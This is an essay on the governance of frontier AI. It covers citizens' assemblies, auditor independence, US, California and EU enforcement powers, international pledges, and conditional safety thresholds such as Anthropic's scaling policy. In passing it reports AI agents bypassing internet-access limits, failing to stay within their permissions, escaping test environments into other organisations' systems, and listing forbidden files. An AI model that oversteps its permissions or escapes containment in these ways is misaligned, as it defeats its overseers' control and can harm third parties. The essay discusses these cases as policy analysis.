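Hélène Landemore, who argued that varied groups judge better than uniform ones, has joined Tang in proposing a global citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) starts from the fact that the heads of several AI companies say they want to slow down but don't. American companies are racing one another, and the United States is racing China. Companies and officials cite the race with China as their main reason for rejecting binding limits, so ending it would remove the best excuse for the race among American companies.

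Many people call such a race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing no matter what the others do. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. All of them would prefer the stag, and a hunter settles for the hare only if he doubts that the others will stay.

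Suppose a share of the stag is worth twice as much as a hare. A hunter should then stay if the chance that everyone else will stay is above 50%. If each of five other hunters is independently 90% likely to stay, that chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each is only 80% likely to stay, it falls to 33%, and a sensible hunter leaves. More trust can therefore lead the hunters to stay without force or any change in what they want.

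Landemore and Tang's argument applies only to competitors who already think the danger of a race outweighs the advantage of a lead. Suppose a company that raced on alone would become 10% more valuable than if everyone slowed down, but would risk a catastrophe that left it with nothing. If the company puts that risk at 12%, racing is worth about 97% of what slowing down is worth (1.1 × 0.88), so it will slow down if it trusts the others to do the same. If it puts the risk at 2%, racing is worth about 108%, and it will race even if it is certain that everyone else has slowed down. The company is then in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassuring it about the others won't change its decision.

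Those competitors need verification and a witness every side trusts before they can be assured. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators inspect their systems with the kind of access employees have. Landemore and Tang object that a rival government would have little reason to trust these evaluators, because the companies would engage them and set the risk thresholds. They want an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

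An assembly of this kind is feasible. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, at first to discuss climate change. But members chosen by lot would need inspectors to tell them whether a data centre was training a forbidden system, and the US and Chinese governments would have to trust those inspectors. Each government might also doubt that the other country's members could speak freely. Ordinary people are better placed to say how much risk is acceptable than to confirm that everyone is keeping an agreement.

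### Who briefs the members, and who has to listen

Whoever chooses an assembly's witnesses can influence its verdict. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a rival design in which 100 Americans chosen by lot would select three constitutions, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Members would first spend three months learning about AI from materials compiled by government and industry experts. If those experts all put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, the members might never hear the case for 12%. Cambridge addressed this problem by hearing from both camps. Organisers could also let members call their own witnesses, or run two assemblies with different witnesses and compare the verdicts.

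AI may change faster than an assembly can meet. The Cambridge board took several months, and AI companies can release new models in less time. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and could later review whether they acted legitimately. That would work for dangers people can foresee.

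An assembly can also meet too early. A post on the same forum, *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, compares a global assembly on AI to one on the environment in the early 1970s. That earlier assembly might have called air pollution urgent and climate change a distant problem, and governments could have cited its conclusion for decades. To address this risk, Frazier would have each council serve for two years and let a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recall it sooner if AI advances beyond what the rules cover.

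His design also gives companies a reason to accept the chosen constitutions, since those that refused would lose federal contracts that required one. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose 150 members met in 2019 and 2020, relied instead on President Emmanuel Macron's promise to pass on its proposals "without filter". His government dropped or weakened many of them, and the members later gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

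A sponsor is more tempted to ignore a verdict when the verdict is about itself. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to run a global deliberation, because they could use their models to question hundreds of millions of people in the same week. But the companies would write the questions, process the answers and decide what to do about them. A government or an independent foundation would be a safer sponsor, as long as it didn't choose all the witnesses.

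If an assembly's verdict were binding, its sponsor could not ignore it, but voters cannot remove people chosen by lot. If a legislature could not overrule the assembly either, it would have the kind of power that Dahl objected to giving guardians. The citizen panel Dahl proposed would avoid this problem because it could only advise. Ireland instead let all its voters make the final decision, but no institution can yet hold such a vote for the whole world.

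## Who decides about frontier AI and to whom they answer

As of December 2026, the company that builds a frontier AI system decides almost alone whether to train and release it. No federal law in the United States, where most of the leading developers work, makes a company get permission first. The main people and bodies with a say have very different powers:

| Who | Source of authority | Evidence they can demand | What they can compel | Who can remove them |
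|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Ownership and company law | Anything inside the company | Starting, delaying or stopping the company's own systems | The directors, and whoever appoints the directors |
| Outside evaluators | Agreements with companies | Whatever the agreement allows | Nothing | The company that engaged them |
| American and British testing institutes | Government departments, plus agreements with companies | Whatever the company agrees to share | Nothing | Elected governments |
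| US federal government | General laws and its own contracts | Records, through investigations | Compliance with general laws | Voters, or Congress by impeachment |
| California | State law | Safety plans and incident reports | Fines, through the courts | The state's voters |
| European Commission | The EU's AI Act | Documents, access to models, source code | Withdrawal of a model from the EU market, on pain of fines | The European Parliament |
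| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly | Nothing | Nothing | The General Assembly, when terms end |

### What companies decide for themselves

Company leaders have the power to decide about frontier AI because they control the computers and the staff, and because no legislature has forbidden what they do. The public never delegated this power to them, but a legislature could still take it away, so it is not guardianship in Robert Dahl's sense.

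In 2026 the companies sometimes chose to slow down. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it stopped most other work in which its most capable models used tools, after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access. Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in tests.

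Delays cost companies money when they are competing, so these decisions are some evidence that the companies took the danger seriously. But each company found the fault itself, judged how bad it was and chose when to resume. If a company's managers had judged differently, no outside body would have had clear legal power to make them stop.

A company's directors can dismiss its leaders, and the rules for choosing directors vary. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares can choose most of the board. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him. Staff and investors may have more influence over who leads a company than the formal rules do. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave.

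### Evaluators who depend on the companies

Outside evaluators such as METR test models with the developer's agreement. In September Dario Amodei promised evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and Altman said OpenAI would match the promise. Evaluators with that access could watch a model during training instead of seeing only the finished product. They still couldn't stop a company from training or releasing a model, and the company could withdraw its voluntary promise.

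Evaluators also want the companies to invite them back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). This pressure could affect how even honest testers classify a borderline result, such as the four runs in the earlier example in which a system listed forbidden files without opening them.

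An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors can be much more truthful when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some of the factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI audits would be harder to recheck because there is no agreed way to measure whether a system is dangerous.

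The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test AI models and answer to elected governments. But neither has a legal right to see a model, so both rely on companies' cooperation. According to ETV Bharat, people in the industry doubt that the American centre has the expertise or money to examine the most complex systems.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that it would work without government oversight and might open by early 2027. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of the same reporting, lists SAFA's planned tasks, including supporting tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents and accrediting auditors.

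The companies compare SAFA to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the brokers' system works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Nobody would supervise SAFA, and the companies it assessed would fund it. This is how overseers usually come to serve those they are meant to oversee, a problem known as capture.

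There are also few people with the right knowledge. 李 names METR's head, Beth Barnes, among the possible scientific advisers to SAFA, along with the researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the American testing centre. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. The same few people could easily end up advising the companies, the state and the body that accredits the auditors, though the list is not evidence that any of them would act improperly.

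### Federal pressure without a licensing law

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a scheme for examining frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results.

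The government does not appoint the auditors. The accord does not specify a common way of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), and it states no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

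The administration has more power than the accord suggests, because it can use contracts and general laws. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. The decision restricts military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. In September, Austin recounts, Trump threatened the companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down.

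By then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was already investigating several of them. Trump later put its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, on the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that coordinates AI policy. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead the force, whose report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February. Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. Austin argues that the accord lets the administration approve the joint safety work it likes and keep the threat of prosecution for any slowdown it dislikes.

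Federal pressure can also make a company more careful. The administration had already made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. In an interview on 6 November, Trump said officials had told the head of a big AI company to get ready for prison, and that the man then changed everything. SMARTmania's *Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc* notes that nobody has confirmed this. If it happened, the government changed a company's behaviour without a charge, a hearing or a published reason, and voters have no way to judge whether the danger was real.

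Trump also said he would work with Democrats on an oversight law as long as the United States did not fall far behind China, which he claimed had no restrictions. But since 2023, China has required companies to register chatbots with regulators before offering them to the public.

On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its job is to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. That does not cover the danger that a well-meaning developer loses control of its own system. Engadget also expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to investigate the companies. From January their committees will be able to subpoena documents and executives to obtain evidence that companies have so far released when it suited them.

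### California's laws and proposals

California makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws in September. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) explains that SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for risk, and that AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Illinois has an audit law too, and New York's law on frontier AI takes effect on 1 January.

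On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from four experts that go much further. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. Officials might also assign auditors to companies, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident. The state could cap the use of AI to design its successors. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

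None of this is law yet, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December. The bill would have to specify how much evidence of danger a shutdown requires. One official might wait for an attack in progress, while another might act on a worrying test result. An official who answers to voters also risks blame for shutting down a harmless system or for leaving a dangerous one running.

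The same week, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit comes after the harm, but it can force a company to hand over internal records. The federal government may take some of these powers away from the states by challenging their AI laws in court, which Trump ordered it to do in 2025.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has gone furthest in writing such powers into law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to demand documents and any other information it needs to check that a company is obeying the law. If that is not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model itself or have independent experts test it, and to ask for the source code.

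*Article 93* lets the European Commission tell a company to reduce a danger, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission must have "serious and substantiated concern" about a large-scale risk before it can order measures to reduce it. This is a precautionary standard, but an adviser who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and one who puts it at 12% might disagree about whether the evidence meets it.

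A company that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three per cent of a year's sales is about 11 days' worth, so a company might rather pay the fine than give up months of sales from a new model. Losing access to some 450 million Europeans is a bigger threat, but the company could still train the model in California and use it there.

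The Commission also has few people to do the work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

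EU oversight of frontier AI had its first real test in 2026, when AI agents got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Companies have to report serious incidents, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said they had done so. But she told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and had no overall picture, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A shorter reporting deadline, such as California's proposed 48 hours, can't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident.

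The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November and received their answers by 24 November. On 4 December, citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission had officially only asked for information.

In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported a dispute over whether the law covers these incidents. The AI Act exempts research and development before a product goes on sale, and the agents escaped during tests. But KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out that Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce dangers that arise from development too. If the exemption applies, Europe's powers will begin only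 once a model is on sale, which may be too late for one that can do damage during testing.

The Commission's authority is delegated, because Europeans elect the European Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. The Commission also faces pressure from people with no vote in Europe, including Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to the tension.

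### International promises

No international body can inspect or stop a frontier system. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, although the United States voted against the appointments. The members serve for three years and write a yearly report on what researchers know. The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and it has no right to see a company's private test results, so what it knows about the most advanced systems depends on what companies publish.

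In November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of danger and shut down systems that go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

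Britain hopes to do better through the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair from January. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global agreement at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Associated Press article *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

King Charles III invited executives to Buckingham Palace on 4 December to launch ten principles for AI, which they had helped to write. The principles say that developers and those who put AI to use should share responsibility for harms they could have foreseen, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that they were not designed to shape future regulation. Like the executives, a hereditary king has no mandate from voters, but he may be a useful host because he isn't competing with any of them.

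### Who gains from a warning and who from a reassurance

Every overseer in the table depends on evidence that comes mostly from the companies, which stand to gain or lose depending on what people conclude from it.

CBS News reported that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the danger to help Anthropic's reputation and business. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, suggested in 2025 that Amodei thought only Anthropic should build AI. Amodei called this an outrageous lie, according to Fortune (2025).

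There is evidence that safety measures can help the companies that call for them. Amodei wants tighter limits on China's access to chips, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. 李 reports that some in the industry fear SAFA's standards could become a barrier to newcomers, especially developers of open models. Investors can also take a warning that a product could overturn the world as a sign that the product is powerful. Amodei replies that his concerns are genuine, and that people can already check some of what he has said. The dispute with the Pentagon supports him to some extent, because Anthropic kept its restrictions at the risk of losing a lot of business.

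The evidence that reassurance serves companies is at least as good. The White House had drafted an order for a regulator run jointly with industry, and 李 reports that it stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly objected. Slower training would probably mean fewer chip sales for Nvidia. Meta rejects common safety standards and says each company should take responsibility for its own products. The day after the White House accord, before any auditor had reported under it, Zuckerberg wrote that it should make people more confident that the technology would work as intended. As with the warnings, there is also contrary evidence, since Zuckerberg has said that Meta delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

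A speaker's motive affects how much a forecast should count, though it does not make the forecast false. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 4% chance that a new system is dangerous, just below the 5% threshold in the earlier example, and the company then warns that it is. If companies warn about 90% of dangerous systems and only 10% of safe ones, the chance rises to about 27%. If they instead warn about 80% of safe systems because warnings attract investors, it rises only to about 4.5%. The minister can then largely ignore the warning, but has no reason to think the system is safer than before.

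The same holds for a company that calls all its systems safe. In either case, actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than words. A company that shelves a profitable model is unlikely to have done so for publicity.

Governments can also look for witnesses with less to gain, and make it safer for insiders to raise the alarm. The EU's whistleblower channel should help, as would the California panel's proposal to protect contractors and former employees who speak out. But officials have interests too. Austin quotes an FTC official who said of the race to build superintelligence that "we need to win". An investigator who holds that view may be as reluctant as the companies to find reasons for delay.

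### Whether anyone asked the public

Amodei's admission that no one had elected him or Altman comes from an interview CBS broadcast in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he added that his discomfort with a few people making these decisions was one reason he had always argued for regulation. The clip spread again in late November 2026 and prompted the Townhall column against putting innovation to a vote. The column's argument also relied on "a government that is meant to regulate the effects of what they build", but the US government has so far settled for a voluntary accord.

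A few days earlier, the journalist Garrison Lovely had made the opposite complaint in his newsletter, Obsolete. He argued that companies ask the public how to adjust the technology but never whether to build it. His example was an exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Anthropic's model, Claude. Lovely called the exercise little more than "market research" because Anthropic could use or ignore the answers. He thought any legitimate democratic process would have to begin by asking whether to develop AI that could replace human workers.

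Axios reported that executives at other companies were criticising a view they said was common at Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei denied holding this view and said he had always written that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. In response, Lovely asked him whether the American public would vote to build a technology meant to replace its labour, or to let AI improve itself. Amodei had not answered when Lovely published.

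In February, Amodei suggested that representative government might one day have a say in Claude's principles, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow. When a CBS interviewer asked him in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he feared that a single government could abuse it as easily as a company could, and that he would prefer "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments. Austin reports that Altman has said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Thomas Christiano defends a division of labour in which citizens make that tradeoff.

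Lovely is right that a decision about how to build something assumes a decision to build it. His claim that no public would vote to build it is weaker, since poll results change with the wording and voters in one survey preferred safety standards to a ban. Elected legislatures could also have stopped the companies and have not done so. Their inaction isn't the same as consent, since it may mean only that most legislators never considered the question or lacked the evidence to answer it. Dahl thought citizens kept control of a delegated power only if they could tell when to take it back, and the companies hold most of the information citizens would need to judge that.

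Companies may also build very powerful AI before the governments Amodei would accept as partners are ready to share decisions about it. He said that joint governance would be "the work of years", but he has also written that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027.

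## Rules that do not wait for agreement on the forecast

People who disagree about how dangerous a technology is can sometimes agree on a rule for it. One adviser may expect a new system to be harmless while another fears a disaster, but both may accept that its maker should report accidents, or stop if a particular warning sign appears. A government that finds such a rule doesn't have to settle which adviser is right, though it still has to decide when to act.

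### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to time controls on a technology. Early on, people can easily change the technology but don't know what effects it will have. Later they know the effects, but so much depends on the technology that change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). In his example, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution that millions of them would cause.

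*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the dilemma is real but less of an obstacle than it sounds. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as by releasing a pollutant that chemists already understand. Late control is also easier when a few competent organisations run the technology, as with nuclear reactors. Control has been hardest when the harm works in a new way, when it depends on how people respond to an invention, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined set of abilities. Frontier AI fits all three descriptions, although only a few companies can build it for now.

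Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to correct. That is good advice for choosing between types of power station, but it is less useful if the first serious fault could be a catastrophe.

### Measures worth having under any forecast

Some precautions cost so little, or have so many other uses, that people with very different forecasts support them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended measures of this kind for AI. Suppose independent testing costs $1 billion and would cut a possible loss of $1,000 billion by $100 billion. By the break-even formula, the testing is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1%, so advisers who put that chance at 2% and 12% would both support it. Someone who put it at 0.2% would not, unless the testing also prevented ordinary harms such as fraud.

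Incident reporting is useful even to people who expect no catastrophe. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction to land. About six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Defences against misuse are useful in a similar way, since repairing a software flaw keeps out criminals whether or not they have AI to help them.

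The mildest measures are usually the easiest to agree on. In the testing example, nine-tenths of the possible loss remains, which the adviser whose estimate is 12% would find alarming, and a government may treat the tests as a reason to do nothing more. Measures can also go unenforced. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts, who disagreed on many points but agreed that whether AI rules stay useful will depend more on enforcement than on scope or technical detail.

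### Rules that depend on a test result

A conditional rule imposes a restriction if a stated result appears, and otherwise leaves the technology alone. Suppose the test is as accurate as the warning system in the earlier example, which flagged 90% of dangerous technologies and 10% of safe ones, and the break-even probability is again 5%. The two advisers would revise their estimates as follows:

| | Before the test | If the test flags the system | If it does not |
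|---|---|---|---|
| More optimistic adviser | 2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| More worried adviser | 12% | 55% | 1.5% |

They disagree about the restriction before the test but will agree after it, whatever the result, because both estimates will then be above 5% or both will be below it. They can therefore accept the rule in advance without settling who was right.

This works only if the test is accurate enough. The optimistic adviser's odds of harm are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, while a 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. A flag must therefore multiply the odds by more than 49/19, or about 2.6, to change that adviser's mind. By the same reasoning, a clean result must cut the worried adviser's odds to less than 0.39 of what they were. Suppose a test flags 60% of dangerous systems and 30% of safe ones. A flag would double the optimist's odds, which raises the chance of harm only to 4%, so the optimist would still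 oppose the restriction. A clean result would cut the worried adviser's odds to 0.57 of what they were, which lowers the chance only to 7%, so that adviser would still want the restriction. The advisers also have to agree on how accurate the test is, and for a new danger they may not.

### Restrictions that expire

Someone who would reject a permanent restriction may accept one that lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it. The deadline also gives legislators a reason to look at the evidence again. But if they can't agree, the restriction lapses by default.

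In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from 1986 and to review the evidence by 1990. Setting new quotas takes three-quarters of the votes, which supporters of whaling have never won, so the ban continues. An American ban on selling many semi-automatic rifles lapsed in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not vote to renew it. Researchers were still unsure of its effect. In both cases the default determined the result, so whoever sets the default also decides which side has to prove its case. Renewal can also become routine, as it did with the American national emergency over Iran.

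### Asilomar and the federal DNA rules

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off recombinant DNA experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. Nobody knew whether such bacteria would be dangerous. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They still disagreed about the danger, but nearly all of them agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk.

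In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued binding rules for the scientists it funded. The rules assigned each kind of experiment a level of containment, from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory. Riskier experiments also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The rules banned a few experiments.

The NIH then relaxed the rules as evidence came in. Biologists found that the usual laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause disease. In one government experiment, scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria seldom if ever infected the mice, though the virus itself infects mice easily. Critics objected that one virus could not represent every danger. Starting in 1979, the NIH exempted many experiments from the rules, and by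 the early 1980s most needed no special precautions.

The organisers of Asilomar invited a few lawyers and some journalists, but no laboratory technicians, neighbours or environmental groups. They also kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. The Cambridge review board gave some residents a say two years later, and in 1978 the health secretary added public members to the NIH's advisory committee.

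These rules had unusual advantages. One agency could enforce them by withholding research funding, companies had hardly begun to invest, and scientists could use mice to test whether one of the main fears was justified. AI companies, by contrast, pay for their own research, and nobody has devised a comparable test for the fear that people will lose control of AI.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

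Gain-of-function research gives viruses new abilities, such as enabling H5N1 bird flu to spread between ferrets. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, replied that his laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower end of the first estimate is more than three million times Fouchier's figure.

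In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH eventually let 10 of them continue.

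The NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department set up a committee to review proposals for research that might create more dangerous pandemic viruses. By 2021 the committee had reviewed only three projects. It saw only the proposals that funding agencies sent it. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department's policy did not explain clearly enough which proposals the agencies should send.

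A project on bat coronaviruses had already shown that even a precise condition for stopping research can depend on the researchers to report when they have met it. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, was using an NIH grant to support experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover these experiments, provided that the researchers stopped work on any altered virus that grew more than ten times as well as the original and told the NIH immediately. In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with an altered virus had become sicker than expected. EcoHealth answered that it had reported the result in 2018. The NIH also said the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have turned into it.

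The pause gave the government time to study the risks, but it did not end the dispute. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again and ordered officials to write another policy.

### Company thresholds for AI

AI companies have written conditional rules for themselves. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a stated level of ability, for example in helping someone make a biological weapon. If the company could not provide them in time, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies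 that have adopted similar frameworks.

Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that governments had been slow to act, that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, and that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The tests were too weak to make the two advisers in the earlier example agree.

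Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delays in two situations, both involving models that could do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses that lead first. If all its close rivals can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. In other situations, it may pause but does not have to.

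Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. They doubt that a report admitting high risk would show governments that the company took the danger seriously, as a pause would have. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. However, the old pledge was never as firm as it seemed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without them. Williams and Freund report that some people felt misled when they learned this.

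In Anthropic's defence, a company has a reason not to admit reaching a threshold that triggers a costly pause. Williams and Freund decided that, on balance, honesty about the constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. The point about incentives is sound, but it applies to any threshold with costly consequences if the company does the measuring. It is therefore as much a reason to have someone else do the measuring as to remove the pause.

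Anthropic later slowed down without the pledge. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also put off the main training of its next model from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*). This is evidence that a company may stop without having promised to, but Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments and not permanent commitments (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*), so nobody outside the company can count on further steps.

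### Who sets the threshold and who checks it

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In 2025 a model reached the first level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that its latest model had not reached this level, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on that judgement alone. Two weeks later its new policy removed the entry-level threshold and kept a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July, and conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

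These changes may be honest corrections to a measure that is hard to define. But Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the trust that can choose most of the directors. The company therefore sets the threshold, decides whether it has been reached, and can move it.

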